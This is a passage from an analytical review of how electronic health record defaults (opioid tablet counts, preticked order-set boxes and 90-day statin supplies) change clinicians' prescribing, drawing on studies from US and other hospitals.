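The new default reduced the average prescription by an estimated 2.1 tablets after adjustment (95% confidence interval, 0.9 to 3.3). The unadjusted average fell by 6.9 tablets at the intervention sites (from 32.2 to 25.3) and by 10.4 at the control sites (from 45.1 to 34.7), so doing the same subtraction with these averages gives a misleading increase of 3.5 tablets relative to the control sites.

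A minority of very large prescriptions inflated those averages, since the median before the change was 15 tablets in both groups. A group that starts at 45 can also drop by more tablets than one that starts at 32, and the researchers used a model that compares proportional changes. Comparing proportions does not by itself reverse the result, because the averages fell by 21% at the intervention sites and 23% at the control sites. The reversal must come from the adjustments for who wrote and received the prescriptions. The increase in small prescriptions is therefore the firmer finding, because it appears in the raw data, while the 2.1-tablet reduction depends more on the statistical model. The medians are consistent with that reduction, falling from 15 to 10 with the new default and from 15 to 12 without it.

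The size of the reduction is also in line with the California study. Montoy's two estimates imply a drop of 1.6 to 3.8 tablets for a cut in the default from 30 tablets to 10. The true effect in the Bronx may have been slightly larger than the estimate, because 26 prescribers worked at both kinds of site and may have carried habits from one to the other. The effect also lasted. From the seventh month on, the share of small prescriptions at the intervention sites rose by another 2.0 percentage points relative to the controls.

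### The month after the prescription

A smaller first prescription achieves little if the patient soon needs another. In the Bronx, about 12% of patients in each group received another opioid prescription within 30 days, and the adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −0.7 to 1.8). Bachhuber and colleagues also found no significant difference in primary care visits, emergency visits or hospital stays. They had no data on care outside Montefiore, so opioid prescriptions that patients received elsewhere would not be counted.

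Patients at the intervention sites received 2.7 fewer tablets across all prescriptions over the 30 days. The total amount of opioid, measured in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which account for differences in strength between drugs, did not differ significantly. It was 15.8 MME lower with the new default, with a confidence interval from 33.8 lower to 2.2 higher. The first prescriptions contained 14.6 fewer MME.

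Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that the 30-day result was uncertain either because the trial was too small or because larger repeat prescriptions made up for smaller first ones. The estimates fit the first explanation better, since the 30-day difference was slightly larger than the initial one, though less precise. If repeat prescriptions had offset the initial reduction, the difference should have shrunk toward zero.

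The more worrying result involves schedule II opioids, such as oxycodone, which US law classes as having a high potential for abuse. Bachhuber and colleagues compared the default's effect on patients prescribed these drugs with its effect on patients prescribed less restricted opioids, such as tramadol. The effect in the schedule II group was 4.8 percentage points higher for repeat prescriptions and 1.7 points higher for emergency visits. The total amount of opioid was also higher, by the equivalent of about five 5-milligram oxycodone tablets.

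Some patients in severe pain may have run out of tablets and come back. If so, a uniform default of 10 tablets suited patients on weaker drugs better than those on stronger ones. But this was one of several exploratory comparisons, and making enough of them will produce some differences by chance. Each figure is also a difference between two effects, so part of the gap could come from improvements among patients on the weaker drugs. The 1.7-point difference in emergency visits is still large enough to deserve attention, because only about 2% of patients in the trial made such a visit. The researchers recommended that hospitals consider separate defaults for schedule II drugs.

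### Leaving the field blank

Some emergency departments have removed the default and required clinicians to enter the number of tablets. An emergency department in Madison, Wisconsin, removed its default of 20 tablets in January 2014 without telling its clinicians. Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues compared about 6,500 opioid prescriptions from before and after the change in *By Default* (2018). The median fell from 20 tablets to 15, and the share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50.0% to 22.8%.

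Smaller prescriptions made up for nearly all of that decline. The share under 20 tablets rose by 25.5 percentage points and the share over 20 by only 1.7, so the default had apparently raised the tablet count in far more prescriptions than it lowered. Part of the change may reflect a wider shift in attitudes, because the department's clinicians also prescribed opioids to fewer patients. The rate fell from about 152 prescriptions per 1,000 adults sent home to about 107, which removing a default tablet count doesn't obviously explain.

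A trauma center in Memphis removed a default of 20 in March 2018. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, examined 2,468 prescriptions for oxycodone with acetaminophen over the four months before and the four months after. The average fell by 15%, from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. Results varied sharply by role:

| Prescriber | Change in tablets per prescription | 95% confidence interval |
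|---|---|---|
| Emergency attending physicians | −4.87 | −6.52 to −3.23 |
| Emergency residents | −5.11 | −7.03 to −3.18 |
| Emergency nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.25 | −8.02 to −4.49 |
| Surgical attending physicians | −5.34 | −7.36 to −3.33 |
| Surgical residents | −0.27 | −1.88 to 1.33 |
| Surgical nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −0.17 | −1.91 to 1.56 |

Inexperience alone can't explain the surgical residents' prescribing, because emergency residents changed their prescribing as much as their attending physicians did. Lord and colleagues doubt that surgical patients needed 20 tablets, since surgical attendings treated similar patients and cut their prescriptions by about five tablets. They think it more likely that the old default had shaped what the surgical residents and assistants considered normal. A prescriber used to signing for 20 tablets may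 keep typing 20 when the field is blank.

In Wisconsin, Santistevan and colleagues raised the related possibility that each doctor had replaced the department's default with a personal one and used it regardless of the patient's condition. The Memphis data can't settle the matter because the researchers did not measure patients' pain or injuries, and they acknowledge that different groups of staff received different feedback about their prescribing. The study also had no comparison hospital, and Tennessee was paying more attention to opioids at the time.

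Removing a default doesn't always reduce prescribing. *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency department where Zwank and colleagues removed a default of 15 tablets and the average rose slightly, from 15.31 to 15.77. This is consistent with the Wisconsin and Memphis results if emergency clinicians prescribe about 15 tablets when there is no default. Removing a default of 20 would then lower the average, while removing a default of 15 would change little. This explanation also fits the results at Penn, where clinicians with a blank field already prescribed a median of 11 to 13 tablets and a default of 10 barely changed the average.

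A blank field can reduce the average prescription about as much as a lower default. In Montoy's study, prescriptions averaged 2.0 fewer tablets with a blank field than with a default of 20, a reduction within the range for defaults of 5 to 15. The two designs differ more in how they affect the standard deviation, which measures how much prescriptions vary around their average. In Memphis, it rose from 6.4 tablets to 7.5 after the default was removed. When UCSF's emergency department lowered its default from 20 tablets to 12 in 2021, the standard deviation fell from 6.8 to 5.2 (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*).

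More variation in tablet counts is good if patients with broken bones get more tablets and patients with sprains get fewer. Santistevan and colleagues suggested that this had happened in their department but had no data on pain or diagnosis to test it. The extra variation might equally come from differences between doctors.

A lower default can also concentrate prescriptions on a single number. After the Royal Hobart Hospital in Australia cut its default for oxycodone from 20 tablets to 10, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 33.7% to 71.3%, while the share for 20 fell from 48.8% to 8.0% (Barrington, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Influences of Software Changes on Oxycodone Prescribing*). After adjustment, the average prescription was 4.55 tablets smaller, more than twice the reduction expected from Montoy's figure of 0.19. But Australia had also reduced the recommended pack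 size for oxycodone from 20 tablets to 10 in 2020, between the study's two periods, so doctors may have been prescribing one pack both times.

### Telling prescribers about the change

Many of these hospitals changed their defaults without announcing it. Some researchers wanted to measure the default's effect alone, and some worried that clinicians who knew about it would deliberately work around it. Announcing a default could strengthen or weaken its effect, depending on why clinicians follow it. An announcement that explains the reasons should strengthen a default that clinicians take as advice, but if they follow it because they haven't noticed the number, an announcement might make them look, and some would then change it.

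The UCSF department told its clinicians about the 2021 change in advance. In the two weeks before cutting the default to 12 tablets, it emailed all of them twice and raised the change at two weekly staff meetings, each attended by 10 to 12 people. The average prescription then fell from 14.01 tablets to 12.00, a reduction of 2.01 (95% confidence interval, 1.44 to 2.58). Based on Montoy's unannounced experiment, in which the same department had taken part, the expected reduction for a cut of eight tablets was about 1.5. Johnson and colleagues conclude that announcing a default does not cancel its effect, and suggest that the announcement may itself have educated clinicians.

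The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. The study had no comparison group, and the average for the earlier period covers more than two years, including the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A gradual decline in prescribing could easily account for the half-tablet difference between 1.5 and 2.0. It's also unclear how many clinicians read the emails. A hospital could test whether an announcement adds anything by lowering the default everywhere and announcing the change only in randomly chosen departments.

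Nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote larger prescriptions than physicians before the change and reduced them more:

| Prescriber at UCSF | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 12.17 | 10.95 |
| Physician assistants | 14.83 | 11.99 |
| Nurse practitioners | 16.49 | 14.16 |

A few nurse practitioners continued to prescribe far more than 12 tablets, which kept that group's average above the default. They had presumably already decided how many tablets to prescribe, and neither the new default nor the announcement changed that. If an announcement mainly helps clinicians who agree with it, the department would need to talk to these prescribers individually.

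Announcing a change to the default also helps clinicians who are expected to check what the software fills in. If they know that the default has dropped from 20 tablets to 12, they can watch for patients who need more and are less likely to sign for 12 without intending to. Some tonsillectomy surgeons in Michigan may have assumed an old default still applied, since none of the 16 whom researchers later interviewed had noticed the cut from 30 doses to 12.

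### Which patients received more than the default

Tonsillectomy patients reported using a median of 6.5 doses, well below Michigan's default of 12, but a quarter had used more than 14. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of the cut in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*. The hospital changed the default only for its pediatric surgeons, and the general ear, nose and throat service was the comparison group. The chief of the pediatric service had emailed colleagues that the order set was changing but had not said how.

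Prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose from 1.4% to 44.3% on the pediatric service and fell to zero in the comparison group, where they were already rare. The number of doses per prescription fell by an estimated 29%. Patients who answered follow-up surveys reported no change in pain control. Chua and colleagues also report no change in refills, but the evidence is weak. They estimated an increase of 22.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 45.5, so their study of 237 patients can't rule out a large rise. Much of the raw difference came from a drop in refills in the comparison group, which the change on the pediatric service is very unlikely to have caused.

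More than a quarter of patients were likely to need over 12 doses, but a surgeon writing the prescription on the day of discharge may have no good way to tell which ones. A refill a few days later could correct the quantity more accurately than the surgeon's guess. If patients can get a refill quickly, a low opt-out rate therefore doesn't indicate carelessness.

Clinicians change a default when it is far from what they think the patient needs. In 2018, Thomas Jefferson University Hospitals in Philadelphia set a default of 10 tablets for all oral opioids and made prescribers enter the length of treatment, which had been optional. Slovis and colleagues studied 78,246 prescriptions from outside the emergency department. The median fell from 54 tablets to 42, still more than four times the default, and at least three-quarters of prescriptions written after the change were for 18 tablets or more.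 The researchers had tried to exclude patients with chronic pain, but they probably missed some, because many prescriptions covered 30 days. Prescribers evidently recognized that 10 tablets would be too few for those patients.

Refill rates in Yale's hospital system give a rough check on whether prescribers made exceptions to the default for the right patients. Yale cut its default after surgery from 30 tablets to 12 in May 2017. Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024), in *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, followed 191,379 operations from then until the end of 2021. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets to 21, while the share of patients who got a refill stayed between 18% and 20%.

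Coppersmith and colleagues credit the default with benefits that kept growing for years, but their study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the default contributed. The share of prescriptions below the default rose from 17.8% to 34.6%, and a default of 12 tablets gives surgeons no reason to prescribe fewer than 12. Opioid prescriptions across Connecticut also fell by 20% over the same years. Surgeons were probably becoming more cautious for reasons that had little to do with the order form.

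Prescribers exceeded the default more often for patients who already had an opioid prescription before surgery than for those who didn't, and the gap widened over time. People who take opioids regularly develop tolerance and often need more to control their pain. In 2017, prescribers exceeded the default for 79.7% of patients with an existing prescription and 65.3% of the others, a gap of about 14 percentage points. By 2021 the figures were 60.6% and 36.9%, a gap of about 24 points. As prescribers wrote fewer large prescriptions overall, they reserved more of them for patients with a likely reason to need one. But an existing prescription is only a rough sign of need, and the researchers had no information about patients' pain.

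## Ticked boxes in hospital order sets

A preticked box in an order set leaves a clinician less to decide than a default tablet count does, because there is no number to adjust. Hospitals have preticked boxes for blood tests, heart monitoring and drugs, and the effect on ordering has ranged from a few percentage points to more than 50.

### A default that a hospital switched on and off

Hershey Medical Center, a Pennsylvania teaching hospital with about 550 beds, has separate order sets for transfusions of red blood cells and of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Each included an optional follow-up test: a hematocrit, which measures the proportion of red cells in the blood, or a platelet count. In 2012 the hospital ticked both boxes to improve monitoring. About three months later it unticked the one for platelet counts and left the other ticked. Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues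 (2015), in *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets*, counted how often clinicians ordered the tests across 3,285 platelet transfusions and 7,578 red cell transfusions:

| Test | Box unticked | Box ticked | Box unticked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 7.0% | 59.4% | 7.5% |
| Hematocrit | 8.3% | 57.5% | (stayed ticked) |

Another cause, such as new residents arriving that week or a senior doctor starting to insist on follow-up tests, could explain the rise in orders for platelet counts only if it also disappeared at about the time the hospital unticked the box. The hematocrit orders make that coincidence even less likely. They averaged 57.5% over the whole period after the first change, including the weeks after platelet count orders had dropped, so clinicians had evidently not stopped ordering follow-up tests in general.

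Raban and colleagues describe the reversal as a deliberate check on the default's effect, but Olson and colleagues give a different reason. Clinicians had complained that the extra platelet counts required too many blood draws through central lines (tubes that run into a large vein) and might cause infections in patients with cancer or blood disorders. The people who ticked the box in the order set had not considered this. The complaints alone could have discouraged testing. But if they had discouraged it much, the final rate should have been lower than the original 7.0%, and it was not.

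The study counted a test only if the clinician ordered it within five minutes of the transfusion, so a doctor who relied on the next morning's routine blood count would appear not to have tested. The default changed what clinicians ordered with the transfusion, but it may have raised the overall testing rate by less than the measured 52 points.

Olson and colleagues seem to go too far in suspecting, because ordering returned to its old level, that clinicians follow order sets with little thought for what the patient needs. Clinicians unticked the platelet count in 41% of transfusions, whereas those at Weill Cornell reversed about 6% of generic substitutions. If everyone who would have added the test when its box was unticked also kept it when the box was ticked, then in every 100 transfusions clinicians wanted the count in 7, rejected it in 41 and went along with the form in the other 52.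 No guideline said whether the count was necessary, so going along with the form in those cases was not obviously a mistake. Trainees also placed most of the orders, and Olson and colleagues note that physicians with more settled habits might question a default more often.

Clinicians evidently did not form a habit of ordering platelet counts during the three months when the counts were routine. In Memphis, by contrast, surgical residents seem to have kept prescribing about 20 opioid tablets after their default was removed. Effort may explain the difference. A resident has to type a number in a blank tablet field, and 20 is as easy to type as 15, while a clinician who wanted to keep ordering platelet counts had to start ticking a box.

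Clinicians can also correct a default by complaining until the hospital removes it. They accepted the preselected platelet count more often than not in individual orders, yet within about three months they had persuaded the hospital to stop preselecting it. Olson and colleagues advise hospitals to preselect only tests that almost every patient gets, since adding a missing test later is more trouble than doing an occasional unnecessary one. Judging by how rarely clinicians had chosen them before, neither of the tests in their own study met that standard.

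### Removing the tick from heart monitoring

Telemetry is continuous remote monitoring of a patient's heart. The American Heart Association recommends it for a limited set of conditions, but hospitals use it much more widely. *Assessing Telemetry Utilization in Inpatient Care*, an audit of 822 telemetry orders, classed 57.9% of them as not based on evidence. Too much monitoring can lead to unnecessary tests, and staff who hear constant alarms may stop responding to them.

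At one academic medical center, the internal medicine residents had their own admission order set, in which telemetry was already ticked. The hospital unticked it in the fall of 2017 because so many patients were on monitors without good reason. According to *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering*, residents ordered telemetry for 76% of the 266 patients they admitted in the 60 days before the change and 23% of the 295 they admitted in the 60 days after. The reduction lasted, with the rate falling from 79.1% to 21.3% over 16 months of data that Raban and colleagues include in their review.

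Two other order sets at the same hospital served as controls. Telemetry stayed ticked in one and unticked in the other, and ordering barely changed in either. A hospital-wide campaign against monitoring would probably have affected both.

The researchers could not determine whether the drop affected patients' care or safety, so it is unclear whether the 21% who still got telemetry were the ones who needed it. Some evidence comes from another hospital, which in 2015 removed telemetry from the admission order set for its hospitalists, the doctors who specialize in inpatient care, and also gave them education, feedback and financial incentives. In a sample of charts, the share of monitored patients with an appropriate reason for it rose from 46% to 72%. Among 100 sampled patients who went without telemetry, none had a condition in the association's strongest category of recommendation and four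 had one in the next category. The hospitalists apparently chose well when telemetry was no longer in the order set, although the other parts of the program may explain much of the improvement.

### A default that outlived its evidence

The Bristol intensive care unit that took starch off its prescribing template also added chlorhexidine, an antiseptic mouthwash, as an automatic order at admission in January 2010. Trials had suggested that the mouthwash prevented pneumonia in patients on ventilators. According to Raban and colleagues, the share of ventilated patients prescribed it rose from 55.3% to 90.4% and stayed high for almost three years.

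The unit's care guidelines had recommended the mouthwash all along. Doctors who left it out before 2010 had probably forgotten it or not got around to ordering it, since few would have had a reason to object. A default suits this situation well because it makes up for a lapse without overruling anyone's judgment. However, the study had no comparison unit, and other efforts to improve ventilator care were under way at the same time.

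Experts later turned against the mouthwash. ECRI's *Exploring oral hygiene's role in reducing ventilator associated pneumonia* quotes 2022 guidance from three US professional societies, which recommends daily toothbrushing without chlorhexidine because the rinse may increase deaths. That risk is uncertain. The Canadian Dental Association (2023) reports on a study that replaced the rinse with a standardized mouth care program for ventilated patients. Their oral health improved, but mortality did not change.

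A hospital that had kept the 2010 default would by then have been giving nearly all its ventilated patients a treatment that the guidance advised against. Its doctors could have unticked the box for each patient, but most would have left it ticked, the same habit that had made the default useful. Someone has to review the template when the evidence changes, and the people who sign orders from it every day may assume that this review has already happened.

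### Changing the list without ticking anything

The intensive care team whose fluid orders fell after it moved lactated Ringer's to the top of a list made two other changes to the same order set. It ticked no boxes and did not tell the residents about the revision. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* gives these results for the two additions:

| Change to the order set | Orders before | Orders after |
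|---|---|---|
| Added regular doses of acetaminophen beside the existing as-needed doses | 0% | 0% |
| Added a new class of stomach-acid drug, histamine-2 blockers | 0% | 20% |

The order set had previously offered only proton-pump inhibitors to prevent stress ulcers in critically ill patients. Histamine-2 blockers work about as well and may cause fewer infections. As orders for histamine-2 blockers rose to 20%, orders for proton-pump inhibitors fell from 45% to 25%. The total stayed at 45%, so residents seem to have treated about as many patients as before but chosen histamine-2 blockers for some of them. Before the change, residents who preferred a histamine-2 blocker had to find it elsewhere in the software, and the study did not count those orders. Some of the 20% may therefore be orders that residents would previously have placed outside the order set.

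Nobody ordered the regular doses of acetaminophen. Residents may have missed the new line, since it sat beside a familiar one for the same drug, or they may have avoided them because many intensive care patients have liver problems.

Taking an item off a list can have a much larger effect. At Bristol, the share of patients who received starch fell from 54.1% to 3.1% after its removal from the template. Presentations by senior doctors about its possible harms had not led to a lasting reduction. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* cites a critical care unit that removed the checkbox for a thyroid test from its admission order set and saw inappropriate orders fall from 60.6% to 20%. It also cites an attempt to discourage unnecessary magnesium tests that instead increased them.

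Removing an item from an order set, like preselecting one, changes what happens when a clinician simply goes down the list. Rearranging the list only makes one choice slightly more prominent. That may explain why the effects of rearranging are small and hard to predict, but one study of 200 patients can't establish a general rule.

### Three versions of the same form

None of these hospitals knew which orders each patient needed. Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013), in *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, got around this by inventing the patients. They asked 72 clinicians at a children's hospital in the US Midwest to write admission orders for six fictitious children, and pediatric experts judged which laboratory tests were worth doing. Each clinician saw three versions of the order form and used each one for two of the children:

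- Nothing ticked, so the clinician had to select every test.
- Everything ticked, so the clinician had to remove the tests that the child did not need.
- Only the experts' recommended tests ticked.

The researchers varied which children were paired with which form, and in what order, so that a difficult case or a tired clinician would not bias the results against one version. A clinician who judged every test on its merits would have ordered the same tests regardless of the form.

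When every test was ticked in advance, clinicians ordered about three more tests per child than with either of the other forms. Medical Xpress's *Researchers find way to reduce unnecessary lab tests, decrease patient costs* (2013) puts the additional cost at about $71. Clinicians left in tests they would not have chosen themselves.

When the form had the experts' choices ticked, clinicians ordered more of the recommended tests than when nothing was ticked, but about the same number of tests overall. *The effects of selection defaults on the ordering practices of clinicians* (Probst, 2011), the dissertation behind the experiment, reports that the increase was in tests the experts had rated "Very Relevant". Victoria Shaffer told Medical Xpress that ticking everything also increased the number of recommended tests ordered, which is unsurprising because they were all ticked.

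If the total stayed the same and the number of recommended tests rose, clinicians must have ordered fewer of the others. A likely explanation is that they read the ticks as advice and took an empty box beside several ticked ones to mean that the test was unnecessary. Effort does not explain the drop, because adding a test that the experts had left out took one click on both forms. Reading the ticks as advice helps when the experts are right, but it could also make clinicians less likely to add an unusual test for an unusual patient. An experiment that scored orders against the experts' list would not detect this.

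The clinicians may have been less careful than they would be on a ward, because no real child could suffer from a missed test or an extra needle. They also knew that someone was studying their orders, which may have made them more careful. As Shaffer pointed out, a hospital can use the recommended version only if its experts agree on which tests to tick, and there was no agreement on platelet counts after a transfusion.

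### A preticked painkiller

Doctors at UCSF wanted to give hospital patients more non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, hoping the patients would then need fewer opioids. They first tried forced entry, which required clinicians to state a choice about NSAIDs before finishing the admission orders. This had no effect, as clinicians ordered NSAIDs for 22% of patients in both the forced-entry and comparison groups.

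Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023) then tested a preticked box in *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia*. They randomized more than 1,000 clinicians at three hospital sites, assigning each one when they first opened the pain section of the admission order set. Half of the clinicians found an NSAID already ticked every time they admitted a patient. The others had to pick one themselves or record a contraindication, meaning a medical reason not to take the drug. The year-long trial covered 9,595 hospital stays and excluded neurosurgery, where bleeding is especially dangerous.

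| By the end of the first full day | Clinician had to choose | NSAID preticked |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician ordered an NSAID | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Patient received an NSAID | 30.1% | 34.4% |

This is the only randomized trial of a ticked box on real patients among the studies here, and its effect, 6.7 percentage points, is by far the smallest. The control group had to make a choice, whereas clinicians at Hershey could pass over an empty box. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not much, because forcing a choice had made no difference in the earlier trial. The type of order seems more important. NSAIDs can damage the kidneys and cause bleeding in the stomach or gut, and Bongiovanni and colleagues suggest that surgeons may prefer to wait a day or so after an operation before starting them.

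About a third of the additional orders had not led to a dose by the end of the first full day. It is unclear whether patients refused the drug or nurses never offered it. Either way, whether a patient received the drug also depended on decisions made after the clinician signed the order, so a study that counted only orders would have overstated the effect on patients.

The default changed the order it was attached to, but use of the opioids it was meant to replace did not fall. Patients received the equivalent of about 31 milligrams of oral morphine a day in the control group and 33 in the preticked group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pain scores were very slightly higher with the preticked box. UCSF was already pressing all its staff to cut back on opioids, which may have left less room for a further reduction.

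### Which defaults clinicians corrected

Clinicians treated some ticked boxes differently from others. The figures for children with asthma in the comparison below, reported by Raban and colleagues, come from a hospital that preselected several boxes in its asthma order set. A peak flow test measures how fast a child can breathe out.

| Order | Ordered without a tick | Ordered with a tick | Not ordered despite the tick |
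|---|---|---|---|
| Child's weight (asthma) | 79% | 95% | 5% |
| Chlorhexidine mouthwash | 55% | 90% | 10% |
| Telemetry | 21% | 79% | 21% |
| Platelet count | 7% | 59% | 41% |
| Peak flow (asthma) | 19% | 56% | 44% |
| NSAID | 36% | 43% | 57% |

Clinicians rarely removed the two orders that most of them had already been placing. For the other orders, how often clinicians had placed them before was a poor guide to how often they rejected them. They had ordered telemetry and peak flow nearly equally often, but rejected peak flow about twice as often. Young children often can't do a peak flow test properly, so some of those refusals were probably right. Leaving telemetry on carries little personal risk for a resident, who could get the blame for removing it if the patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous. Clinicians rejected NSAIDs, which can injure the patient directly, at the highest rate.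 The data come from different hospitals with different staff, so the pattern is only suggestive.

In *Better Medicine by Default* (2014), Ansher, Ariely and colleagues gave 45 medical residents three case studies and randomly assigned them to order sets with either every option ticked or none. Residents with ticked boxes ordered more unnecessary items, and those with empty boxes left out more necessary ones. Both effects seemed to be confined to less serious errors. Residents mostly corrected wrong defaults that could have done real harm.

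This is more consistent with clinicians keeping defaults to save effort than with inattention alone. But the experiment had only 45 residents and three cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on serious errors.

The NSAID trial offers a larger test, because the researchers could identify patients whose records already showed a contraindication, such as chronic kidney disease or past bleeding in the gut. About a quarter of the patients had one. The published counts make it possible to work out how often clinicians ordered the drug for each group:

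| Patients | Clinician had to choose | NSAID preticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a recorded contraindication | 18% | 25% | 7 points |
| Without one | 43% | 49% | 6 points |

With the box ticked, clinicians declined the drug for 75% of patients with a contraindication and 51% of the others. This gap of 24 percentage points measures selective opting out, and it was almost the same in the control group (25 points), where nothing was ticked. Many clinicians were taking the patient's condition into account, but those who were going to check did so on either form. The tick raised ordering by about the same amount whether or not the patient had a contraindication, so it added orders both for patients who should have had the drug and for patients who probably should not have.

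These contraindications came from diagnosis codes, allergy lists and kidney tests, so they are an imperfect guide to which orders were wrong. A doctor may reasonably give a short course of an NSAID to someone who had a bleed years ago, and some patients had contraindications that the researchers could not extract from the records. Even so, clinicians using the ticked version ordered NSAIDs for a quarter of the patients with a recorded contraindication, although both versions of the form listed the main ones directly below the order.

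Bongiovanni and colleagues found no clear sign that the additional orders harmed patients. Deaths and new bleeding in the gut were about equally common in the two groups, and new kidney injury occurred in 8.9% of control stays and 9.5% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. UCSF nevertheless changed the software when the trial ended, so that the box now starts unticked for any patient whose record shows a contraindication. A clinician who still wants the drug has to tick the box.

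## Ninety-day statin prescriptions and automatic palliative care consultations

UCSF's preticked box led to more NSAID orders but did not reduce the opioids that patients took. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have tested two defaults that were also meant to affect more than what clinicians ordered. One lengthened statin prescriptions and aimed to get patients to take the drug more regularly. The other ordered a palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospital patients and aimed to improve their care and shorten their stays. Clinicians left each default in place more than 90% of the time.

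### From 30 days to 90

Most people who start a statin need it for years, and with a 90-day supply they collect tablets four times a year instead of 12. In November 2022, Penn changed the default supply in its primary care EHR from 30 days to 90. The new default came with three refills, or about a year's worth of tablets, according to *Our research makes it easier for patients to take their statin meds*, a summary from CHIBE, Penn's behavioral economics center. Clinicians could still choose a shorter supply.

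*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* compares 5,698 statin prescriptions from the months before the change with 18,530 from the 14 months after it. The share written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%.

The researchers compared statins with levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that patients also take every day for years and whose default Penn had not changed. If insurers had begun to cover longer supplies, or clinicians had become more eager to spare patients trips to the pharmacy, prescriptions for both drugs should have lengthened. Ninety-day statin prescriptions rose by 21.0 percentage points, and the adjusted increase relative to levothyroxine was 20.3 points (95% confidence interval, 18.3 to 22.2). Trends that affected both drugs therefore explain very little of the rise. The comparison would not account for anything that affected statins alone, such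 as a new insurance rule for cholesterol drugs.

The small difference between those two figures also suggests that clinicians who signed 90-day statin prescriptions for over a year did not start writing longer prescriptions for thyroid tablets. They may already have been writing most of their thyroid prescriptions for 90 days. If not, the default seems to have changed their statin prescriptions without changing their general prescribing habits.

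### Whose prescriptions changed

Before the change, clinicians overrode the 30-day default in about 71 of every 100 prescriptions. Afterward, they shortened the 90-day default in about 8 of every 100. If the patients were similar in both periods, the default determined the length of the remaining 21 prescriptions per 100.

Those 21 were spread unevenly among patients. Under the old default, clinicians wrote fewer 90-day prescriptions for Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid (the US public insurance program for people with low incomes) and people in zip codes with a median household income below $50,000. Under the new default, all of these groups except Hispanic patients were as likely as others to get a 90-day prescription. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients shrank from 19.9 percentage points to 6.9. Penn Medicine's announcement of the results, *Nudge boosts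 statin-prescribing, means fewer pharmacy trips* (Otto, 2025), quotes a researcher as saying that the default eliminated the disparities "completely", which is wrong for Hispanic patients.

The researchers offer three explanations for the original gaps. Some insurers used to limit prescription sizes, patients used to face larger co-payments before the stronger statins became available as generics, and clinicians may have made assumptions about what certain patients could afford. The first two were once sensible reasons to prescribe 30 days at a time. A clinician who still followed them in 2022 may have believed they were adapting the prescription to the patient, even though the circumstances had changed.

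A short supply avoids wasting tablets when a patient may soon need a different dose, but fewer than 3% of patients had the type or strength of their statin changed within 90 days, both before and after Penn switched the default. Avoiding waste could therefore have justified only a small part of the 29% of prescriptions that had been for less than 90 days. The study can't show how many patients had asked for a smaller supply, perhaps to spread out the cost. Alexander Fanaroff, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that cost may matter less now that statins are generic.

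Clinicians' discretion over prescription length was therefore probably worth little to most patients, and it had worked against those already worse off. The default narrowed the gaps because clinicians no longer chose the length of most prescriptions, not because it corrected anyone's assumptions about patients. It would have narrowed them just as effectively if 90 days had been the wrong length.

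Those assumptions may still affect which prescriptions clinicians shorten. According to Penn LDI, 85% of Hispanic patients received 90 days under the new default, which implies a rate of about 92% for non-Hispanic White patients. Clinicians therefore shortened the supply for roughly 15% of Hispanic patients and 8% of non-Hispanic White patients. The researchers presume that clinicians who chose 30 days had clinical reasons or were following the patient's wishes, but they did not check. Penn could now check their reasons more easily, because the new default reduced shorter prescriptions from nearly a third of the total to a twelfth, and someone had to choose each of them deliberately.

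### Whether patients took the tablets

The researchers did not measure whether patients took their statins as prescribed (adherence), but they cite earlier studies in which patients with longer supplies had better adherence and lower mortality. In a study covered by the review *Medication and health-related outcomes by prescription lengths*, patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs had tablets in hand 77% of the time with 90-day supplies and 62% with 30-day supplies. Another review, *Strategies aiming to improve statin therapy adherence in older adults*, cites a second study in which the odds of good adherence were three times as high when the first supply lasted more than 60 days as when it lasted 30 days or less.

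This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Prescription and dispensing duration of medicines for hypertension and other chronic conditions*, a review of international policies, found no randomized trials of longer supplies and warns that the usual measures of adherence are hard to separate from the size of the supply. Those measures count the days for which a patient has collected enough tablets. A patient who collects a statin once and stops taking it after a week counts as covered for 30 days with a 30-day supply and 90 days with a 90-day supply. Doctors may also give longer supplies to patients they expect to take their medicine reliably.

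A policy change at a Thai military hospital avoids the second problem, because the hospital lengthened prescriptions from 30 days to 90 without leaving the choice to individual doctors. Jarujumrus and Taychakhoonavudh (2023), in *Impact of prescription length supply policy on patient medication adherence in Thailand*, studied patients there with high cholesterol or type 2 diabetes. These patients' adherence rose to about the level of similar patients whose insurance had always provided 90 days. But this study also measured how many tablets patients collected rather than how many they took.

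A 90-day supply saves patients trips to the pharmacy even if adherence stays the same, and a longer supply of a cheap generic does little harm. Penn has since extended the 90-day default to some blood pressure and diabetes drugs. The decision is reasonable, but it is based on evidence about what clinicians prescribe. Penn LDI reports that the researchers plan to study whether patients take their medication more regularly and whether their heart health improves.

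### A consultation ordered by default

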